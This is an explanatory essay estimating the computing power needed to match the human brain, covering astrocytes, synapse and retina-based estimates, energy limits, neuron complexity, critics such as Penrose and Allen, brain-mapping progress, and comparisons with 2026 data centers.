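Computer simulations show that the mathematics works. In one test, the researchers stored 25 small photographs in the network and retrieved the four they tried. In another, they trained a less idealized version to restore pictures with about 40% of the pixels hidden. The less idealized version matters because the main proof requires the influence between any two branches to be equally strong in both directions, which is unlikely in real cells. But neither test used data from living astrocytes or came close to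 the predicted maximum capacity.

Measurements show that astrocytes contact huge numbers of synapses, respond to neurons and affect memory. The claim that the connections between their branches store memories is still a theory. If it is right, stopping calcium from spreading inside astrocytes should badly impair recall. Such a result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because blocking calcium might also disrupt the support that neurons need.

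The model also has a problem with speed. How fast the astrocyte works does not affect which memories the model can store, but it does affect how long retrieving them takes. People can recognize a familiar face in less than half a second. If an astrocyte needs several seconds to respond, it cannot be part of that process, though it could still help with slower recall.

### How much computing could astrocytes add?

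The main argument that glial cells add little to the brain's computation is that astrocytes signal slowly. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* (2015) relies on a 1998 experiment by Eric Newman and Kathleen Zahs, who poked glial cells in a rat's retina and watched waves of calcium spread from cell to cell. The waves traveled at 13.8 micrometers a second in one preparation and 23.1 in another. The largest wave, in the slower preparation, grew to about 400 micrometers across, which would have taken around 14 seconds. AI Impacts notes that electrical signals in neurons are about a million times faster.

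Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew a similar conclusion when they studied the requirements for running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer, known as whole brain emulation. They wrote that calcium signals in glia generally take seconds or more, so a simulation would not need to update glia as often as neurons. If a computer updated each neuron every millisecond and each glial cell every second, each glial cell would need a thousandth as many updates as each neuron.

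According to a popular article that AI Impacts cites, about two-thirds of the brain's energy goes on helping neurons send signals. If glia did far more computing than neurons, one might expect them to use at least as much energy. AI Impacts counts this as only mild evidence against glia doing that much computing. It is also weak because slow devices can be much more efficient than fast ones, as with the low-voltage chips that Markov discusses, so astrocytes might do a lot of slow computing using little energy.

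Newer findings weaken the argument from speed. Kozachkov and colleagues cite research showing that astrocytes respond to neurons on timescales from several hundred milliseconds to minutes. The fastest responses occur in small parts of the cell, where the signal doesn't have to travel far. A wave that takes many seconds to cross a group of cells is therefore a poor guide to what happens at a single synapse. Such a wave may also not be typical of healthy tissue, since Newman and Zahs set off the waves by poking the cells.

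Local signals also matter because they increase the number of units that might compute. If calcium always spread through the whole cell, each astrocyte could be treated as one slow unit, and there would be at most 24 billion units. If each branch responds separately, there could be nearly as many units as synapses.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that each synapse carries one signal a second and has its own astrocyte branch. The ratio of astrocyte computing to neuron computing is then:

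updates of the branch per second × (operations per update / operations per synaptic signal)

The table adds the neurons' own share, so a total of 1 would mean that astrocytes contribute nothing.

| Assumption | Updates per second | Operations per update, relative to one synaptic signal | Total computing, relative to neurons alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches respond only to slow waves | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
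| Branches respond quickly and locally | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Each quick response is ten times as complicated | 3 | 10 | 31 |
| Each branch combines signals from a million others | 3 | 1,000,000 | 3 million |

Three updates a second is a generous estimate, because it assumes every branch always works at close to the fastest speed reported. Even at that rate, fast local signals multiply the total by only 4, or by about 30 if each response is ten times as complicated as a synaptic signal. AI Impacts' estimate that glia may add "a small factor" could therefore be somewhat too low, but the newer findings on speed do not raise it by many orders of magnitude.

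The astrocytes that Dewa and colleagues studied in their memory experiments add even less to the total, because they changed over hours and days. A simulation could represent these changes with a few numbers per cell, updated every minute or so, which would take almost no computation compared with simulating the neurons. But a simulated brain that left these changes out might forget things that a real one would remember.

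Only the last row of the table would put the brain far beyond the usual estimates. It corresponds to the full version of the model by Kozachkov and colleagues, in which every branch has a separate connection to every other. Experimenters could in principle measure the number of connections per branch by stimulating individual branches and recording which others respond. If they found tens of connections, astrocytes would add one or two orders of magnitude. For glia to make the brain far more complex than assumed, each branch would need thousands of connections or more, all separately adjustable.

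## How much computing would match a human brain?

A computer that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100 chip, could probably do any mental task a human brain can do, if it had the right software. This figure is very uncertain because nobody knows how much of the activity inside a neuron matters, which is the main reason most serious estimates range from 10¹³ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the largest AI data center of 2026 can perform more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, so today's hardware would be insufficient only if the brain were more complex than nearly all of these estimates suggest.

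Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts while writing *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He used the brain to estimate an amount of computing that would be enough for any task it can perform. The minimum may be much lower, because a better design might need less computing.

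Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and he sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These are a philosopher's personal judgments, and he warns that the experts who talked to him may have leaned toward lower figures.

### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method multiplies three numbers:

number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

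Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. AI Impacts starts with the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in all. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so AI Impacts multiplies that count by 1.3 to 2.3 to cover the rest of the brain, which gives a figure similar to Carlsmith's.

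Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average is far lower because firing uses a lot of energy. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 pulses a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 pulses a second. Carlsmith assumes an average of 0.1 to 1, which gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals through synapses each second.

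When a signal crosses a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent this with a single addition, so Carlsmith's low estimate is one operation per signal. His high estimate is 100, which covers the 40 operations that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed to model how each signal's effect rises and fades, and leaves room for other complications. The total is then between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

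A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires, and it may have to check many times a second even if no signals arrive. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations to simulate one neuron for a millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the neuron's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning probably adds little more, since the standard method for training artificial neural networks roughly doubles the computing a network needs, and many of the changes involved in learning happen slowly in the brain.

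In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same method to estimate 10¹⁷ operations per second. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second through each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. His firing rate is at least 100 times higher than Carlsmith's. At one signal a second, Bostrom's calculation would give about 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a computer can ignore a synapse while no signal is crossing it. If it had to update every synapse each millisecond, the total would be between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even with only one operation per update.

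### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job is well understood, find out how much computing a machine needs to do the same job, and scale up. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports whether there is an edge or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. Programs for robot vision needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take:

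1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. He did not think this was enough computing to simulate real neurons, since it allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each one.

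*Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version of the calculation, which scaled up by the number of neurons instead and gave 10¹³. On that basis, Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. His hardware forecast was good. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is enough to meet either estimate if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

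The weak point in Moravec's estimate is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it also adapts to different light levels and anticipates where a moving object will be. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the pulses that cells in the retina send to the brain. Carlsmith calculates that these networks need 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each output cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

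But the networks imitate the retina's exact output, which is harder than doing something equally useful. One of them would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to a small black-and-white image. An efficient image-recognition network uses only about half as much to name the main object in each of ten larger color images a second. Much of the retina networks' computing therefore probably goes into details that an equally useful network wouldn't need.

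Carlsmith also scaled up from the computing used by an image-recognition network, whose task resembles part of what the brain's visual areas do. His estimates range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he has little confidence in them because he had to guess what share of the visual areas' work the network does.

### Limits from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how much information it can erase. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the brain can erase at most:

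20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

An ordinary computer erases at least a few bits in each operation. If a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about eight bits, a perfectly efficient computer using as much power as the brain could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Matching the brain could take more computing than this limit, because the brain might do some of its work without erasing information, as a reversible computer would, or might use physical processes that take little energy in living tissue but a lot of computing to simulate. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked still thought the true requirement was well below the limit. One reason is that real neurons seem far from perfectly efficient. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If that holds throughout the brain, it handles between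 about 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which is close to the range from counting synapses.

AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compares brains and computers by how fast they move information around. A standard test for supercomputers measures how many connections in a large network they can follow each second. AI Impacts estimates that the brain would score between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴. The low end is about the same as the score of the record-holding supercomputer of the time, and the high end is 30 times as much. Computers with such scores would typically perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The method is useful because communication often limits computers' speed, but it relies on the number of synapses, so it is only partly independent of the other estimates.

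### How much detail does a model need?

Much higher figures come from attempts to imitate the brain's biology more closely. In their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed for several levels of detail:

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their pulses | 10¹⁸ |
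| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail somewhere between individual neurons and cell chemistry, which would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. But emulating a particular person is more demanding than matching human abilities, because the emulation also has to preserve that person's memories and habits.

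Estimating computing power by counting parts can be misleading if you don't know what the parts do. An Nvidia V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That estimate would be 200,000 times too high, because the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

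There is some evidence that the brain's details matter less than their number suggests. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crustaceans. Very different neurons and synapses could produce almost the same rhythm, so a machine could produce it without copying any particular set. However, Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it switch smoothly between modes, which most computer models cannot do.

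The activity of thousands of neighboring neurons also seems to follow only about ten independent patterns, according to research that Carlsmith cites. This may be partly because single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many to represent one quantity. Good expected machines not to need this redundancy.

### Do single neurons do more than assumed?

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Loeb argues that forecasters have underestimated the complexity of neurons. Loeb compares the study of the brain to astronomy. As rockets got faster, astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought. Engineers can put as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain, but neuroscientists now know that a neuron is vastly more complex than a transistor.

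This is a good objection to treating a neuron as a transistor, but the estimates above don't do that. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows each neuron 10,000 operations a second, and each operation takes thousands of transistor switches. New research has also sometimes reduced the amount of computing the brain seems to do, by lowering estimates of the average firing rate and the number of glial cells.

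The best evidence for extra complexity concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. In simple models, dendrites only carry signals to the cell body, and the neuron fires if their total is high enough. In real neurons, signals that arrive close together on one branch can set off an electrical pulse there. In living rats, one research group recorded five to ten times as many pulses in dendrites as in cell bodies.

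Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, suggested why dendrites might nevertheless add little computing. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. The simple model needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 operations to decide whether to fire, or 1,010 in all. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up its 100 inputs and makes a similar decision. The branches need 10 × 110 operations, and the cell body needs another 20 to combine their results, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can now do more interesting things with only 11% more computing. Because dendrites divide like the branches of a tree, there can't be more such decisions than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total would rise only about 11-fold.

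The argument is weaker if a computer has to check every branch each millisecond. A synapse receives a signal about once a second or less often, so a model that computes only when a signal arrives needs very little computing. Adding 100 or 1,000 branches that need constant updates could multiply the computing needed by a similar factor.

### The neuron that took a deep network to imitate

In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev and colleagues provided striking evidence that individual neurons are complex. They fed random signals into a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. They reported that a network needed five to eight layers to match the simulation well.

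Carlsmith analyzed a seven-layer version of the neural network from a 2020 preprint, which reproduced about 95% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. It needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed as much, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect lasts relatively long and depends on the voltage around it. When the researchers removed its effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

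The total of 2 × 10²¹ is probably too high, even for exact imitation. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are cells in the cerebellum with only a few synapses each, which should be much easier to imitate. Counting only the cortex gives about 3 × 10²⁰. The researchers also expected that someone might find a smaller network that works as well. Their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it replaced, so much of the biological detail was unnecessary for predicting what the neuron does.

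It is also unclear whether the brain needs such precise behavior from its neurons. Predicting a system can take far more computing than the system itself can usefully perform. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane couldn't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that a network of this size can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than simple models assume. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that a neuron could do this.

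### Dettmers's argument against a singularity this century

In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers used the complexity of neurons to argue that a singularity is unlikely before 2100. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that computers would match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and its intelligence by about 2030. Dettmers thought Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power relied on outdated neuroscience. He compared each neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of neural network often used to recognize images, with pulses in the dendrites acting as some of its layers. He estimated the whole brain's computing power at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and called this a lower bound because it left out most of what proteins and genes do inside the cell.

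Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't rule out a singularity this century. Dettmers put the practical speed of the fastest computer of July 2013 at 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 21 doublings below the estimate. If speed doubled every two years, computers would reach it in the mid-2050s. They would fail to reach it this century only if each doubling took more than four years. Dettmers's conclusion therefore also depends on computing slowing down, and he argued that forecasts of its growth were too optimistic.

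Instead, developers closed the gap in 13 years by building much larger systems. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that peak, which is more realistic in practice, it would still be within a factor of two of Dettmers's estimate.

The estimate may also be too high for the purpose. Dettmers writes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, but that the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, performs almost all of its important functions. If so, a machine could do most of what makes people intelligent without most of the computing. A few people have been born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence, though others dispute this. Carlsmith would still include the cerebellum, because some tasks that need skilled movement, such as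 surgery, probably depend on it.

Dettmers also gives the average firing rate as about 200 pulses a second, at least 200 times Carlsmith's figure. Using that higher rate would inflate any estimate based on it. The proteins and genes he left out are complicated, but many of the processes they control take seconds or longer. Like the slow signals in glial cells, these processes may matter a great deal to the brain without requiring many operations per second.

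### Penrose's objection

Roger Penrose's objection is different in kind. He argues that human thought depends on physics that no ordinary computer can reproduce, however fast it is. The argument, which he developed in books published in 1989 and 1994, begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931:

1. A computer that proves theorems follows a fixed set of rules.
2. If the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, and can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that they cannot prove.
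3. A mathematician who understands the rules can see that the statement is true.
4. The mathematician must therefore be doing something other than following those rules. Since this applies to any set of rules, human understanding is not a computation.

The main reply is that the third step assumes too much. Gödel's theorem guarantees that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, so a mathematician has to know that they are consistent to know that the statement is true. This may be easy to check for a simple set of rules, but if the brain is a computer, its rules are enormously complicated, and mathematicians have no way of checking that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. People make mistakes, so their reasoning may well be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't show that the brain is more than a computer.

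Penrose's account of the physics is also doubtful. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough for his argument, because a conventional computer can simulate it, if very slowly. He therefore proposed that an undiscovered law governs how quantum states collapse. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of the cytoskeleton. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that delicate quantum states in the brain would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others dispute Tegmark's assumptions, but Elhefnawy (2022) notes that theories of this type had no experimental support.

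If Penrose were right, his claim would matter much more than any estimate of the brain's complexity. If the brain needs a million times more computing than expected, machines will only take longer to match it, since enough progress will eventually supply that computing. But no amount of progress would let an ordinary computer carry out a process that cannot be computed, so engineers would have to build a different kind of machine that used the same physics as the brain.

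Microtubules might also do ordinary computing. One group at the 1992 workshop suspected that the cytoskeleton, which includes microtubules, does so. That would again only delay the point at which computers match the brain. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Jack Tuszynski of 10²¹ FLOP/s, while Elhefnawy attributes a figure of about 10²⁸ to Tuszynski and colleagues. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply, because if each operation erased even one bit, the brain would need more than a million times as much power as it uses.

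### How long would a more complex brain delay machines?

If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and matching a brain takes k times more computing than expected, machines that can do it will reach any given price 1.7 × log₂(k) years later. For simplicity, the last column of the table assumes that performance per dollar stops rising once chips have improved 200-fold, which is about where Ho and colleagues expect the efficiency of present chip technology to reach its limit.

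| Extra computing the brain needs (k) | Doublings | Delay | Extra machines needed if chips stop after a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.7 years | None |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 17 years | 5 times as many |
| 1 million times | 20 | 34 years | 5,000 times as many |
| 10 billion times | 33 | 56 years | 50 million times as many |

A 200-fold gain is enough for the first row. For the others, developers would also need more machines or software that uses fewer operations. Software that is 1,000 times more efficient would make up for the brain being 1,000 times more complex than assumed.

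The need for electricity would make it hard to rely on machines alone. At the ceiling on energy efficiency, chips could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 3.4 watts, less than the brain uses. If matching the brain took ten billion times as much computing, the chips for one brain-equivalent would need 34 gigawatts, nearly 3% of the capacity of all American power plants. A government might build one such machine, but there would not be enough electricity to run millions of them.

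Smaller gaps need not delay the first machine, because a developer can buy more chips instead of waiting. An H100 costs about $26,000. If the brain needs 1,000 times as much computing as an H100 provides, the chips would cost $26 million, and if it needs a million times as much, they would cost $26 billion. The largest cloud companies already spend more than that every quarter. The delay in the table matters more for a singularity, because one artificial researcher that costs $26 billion would hardly speed up science. If the price fell to $26,000, the same money would buy a million of them, which might transform science.

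### How today's data centers compare

Meta's Prometheus, the largest site in late May 2026, had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 has since reached about twice that. The table compares Colossus 2 with the main estimates of the brain's computing power, counting one H100 as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s needed | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|---|
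| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 15 million |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Bostrom, from synapses | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 15,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Dettmers, neurons as small networks | 10²¹ | 1 million | 1.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 0.00015 |

Skeptics at the 1992 workshop put the brain as much as ten orders of magnitude ahead of the computers of the day, and Colossus 2 has reached even that level. The fastest computer on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993, was a Thinking Machines CM-5 that ran at about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Ten orders of magnitude more is 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Computers reached that speed about 30 years sooner than they would have by doubling every two years, because developers spent so much more on each system. The comparison somewhat overstates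 the progress, since the CM-5's speed is for more precise arithmetic.

These figures don't show that a data center can do what 1.5 million people can do, because FLOP/s measure only how fast a machine does arithmetic. The machine also needs enough memory. Moravec estimated that each synapse stores about one byte, which comes to 100 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses. One H100 may match the brain's speed, but it has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold as much information. The chips also have to exchange that information quickly enough to keep working, or much of their peak speed is wasted.

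Software is a bigger gap than hardware, because a computer as fast as a human brain still needs the right program to match one. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop has enough computing power to simulate a nervous system this small, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Researchers didn't know enough about how its neurons behave.

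Developers of modern AI find such programs by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. People also need years to learn. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times that amount, yet the model, released in July 2025, still could not do everything a 30-year-old can.

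## Does AI need to reproduce the brain's complexity?

AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work that people do without reproducing the brain's complexity. In late 2026, AI systems settled mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and nothing in the published designs of such systems corresponds to a dendrite or a glial cell. The brain's complexity is mainly a problem for people trying to copy one. Brains still see more reliably, learn from far less data and use far less energy, and nobody knows yet whether machines will need to be more brain-like to match them.

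### Three routes to a capable machine

Engineers could try to build a machine with a brain's abilities in at least three ways. They could emulate a brain by mapping its cells and connections and running a detailed model of them on a computer. They could work out the principles the brain uses and write software that applies them. Or they could train a system on examples until it performs well, whether or not it works like a brain.

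Extra complexity makes emulating the brain harder at every step. If glial cells or the chemistry inside dendrites affect what a person thinks, researchers have to measure them, include them in the model and pay for a larger computer. Complexity affects the search for principles less, since a simple principle can lie behind complicated tissue. The heart is complicated, but surgeons can keep a patient alive for hours with a machine that only pumps blood and adds oxygen to it. Complexity affects training least, because a developer needs data, computing power and a way to score the results, but doesn't need to know how the brain produces its own.

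Today's leading AI systems are built by training and borrow only loosely from biology. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by an adjustable number, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. This difference is crucial for anyone who hopes to live on inside a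 computer, but it matters much less for a machine built to prove theorems.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review, in response to Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough because somebody also had to write much smarter software. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their claim that nobody can create such software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

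Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. The extract in Kling's *The Complexity Brake* contrasts the brain with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Allen and Greaves argue that evolution and experience have shaped every circuit in the brain individually, so the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it.

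Allen and Greaves did not think copying a brain would avoid the problem. They compared it to simulating a bird's flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as saying that a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy "isn't sufficient", because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. They were equally doubtful about building an intelligent machine from scratch, since they thought the same brake applied to AI research.

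AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that Allen's article gives no measure of how fast brain science or AI was progressing, or of how far either had to go. Without those measures, readers can't tell from slow progress whether a field will reach its goal by 2045.

Their claim about software has aged worst. It assumes that people must understand an ability before they can program it, but training makes that unnecessary. Developers of language models trained networks to predict text, and the networks became able to answer questions about it, though the developers never worked out how people understand a sentence. The assumption was reasonable in 2011, because neural networks had not yet had their great successes.

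### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves did not seem to have read his book on the singularity. His most interesting argument, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), is that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they said, because it has to fit in the genome.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose the genome listed every connection in the brain separately. To pick out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would take:

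100 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 460 trillion bytes

Kurzweil puts the design information in the genome at tens of millions of bytes, about ten million times too little to specify the brain without repetition. He concludes that the brain must repeat the same patterns of neurons a great many times.

The biologist PZ Myers had objected to this argument a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010). He argues that the genome only starts a process, and that the activities and interactions that follow keep adding information, so the size of the genome does not limit how complex the result can be.

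The genome is too small for evolution to have specified every brain circuit individually, contrary to what Allen and Greaves suggested. But a grown brain also reflects the chemistry of the developing embryo and years of experience, and anyone who wants to emulate a particular person has to capture their effects.

Kurzweil noted that AI systems also gain information from experience, which makes his argument much more relevant to training AI than to emulating a brain. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, all set by training rather than by hand, and the program that trained it is tiny in comparison. A short program can produce a very complicated system if that system can learn.

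Kurzweil favored looking for the brain's principles. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, on a module of about 100 neurons that occurs some 300 million times. That would come to 30 billion neurons, nearly twice as many as Azevedo and colleagues counted in the cortex. Researchers may still find such an algorithm, but developers built language models without it.

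In another reply to Allen and Greaves, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) instead defends emulation, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system they don't understand. Researchers have now mapped enough nervous tissue to begin testing this claim.

### How much of the brain have researchers mapped?

To map the connections in a brain, researchers preserve it chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and AI software traces every neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes.

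The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal with a complete brain map. A female's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Google Research announced a complete map of a male's brain and nerve cord in *A connectomics milestone*. The map, the largest brain map yet, contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*.

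In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces of the brain. The best-known mouse sample is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and that software detected 523 million synapses, though by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the long nerve fibers. A similarly sized sample of human temporal cortex makes up 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 neurons.

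Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The 1986 map of the roundworm *C. elegans* cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs around $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will approach $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the cost of mapping a human brain to $86 billion. The price would have to fall another hundredfold in about five years, while the last hundredfold fall took decades.

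Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from correcting mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better AI could therefore make brain maps far cheaper, in which case AI would help achieve emulation, which was once expected to produce AI.

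### What can the resulting models predict?

Work on the fly gives the best evidence that a map of a brain's connections can explain much of how it works. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used a map of the female fly's brain to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron simply adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge and fires if the total is high enough. The researchers took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the map, and used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited the next one.

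They adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that activating the sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond in feeding and grooming, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular cells. Of 164 predictions they compared with experiments, 91% were correct.

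This result is remarkable for such simple neurons and counts against the complexity brake. But Shiu and colleagues mainly tested two well-studied circuits. Their model neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real ones fire spontaneously. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the chemicals that change how circuits behave over longer periods.

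In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the simulation's accuracy as 91%, but this figure seems to come from Shiu's tests of circuits, not from comparing the simulation with the behavior of real flies. The simulated fly can't form memories because its synapses never change.

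*C. elegans* better supports Allen and Greaves's argument. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes other than those expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside the synapses. Recent models reproduce simple behaviors such as crawling, but still not the worm's full range of behavior.

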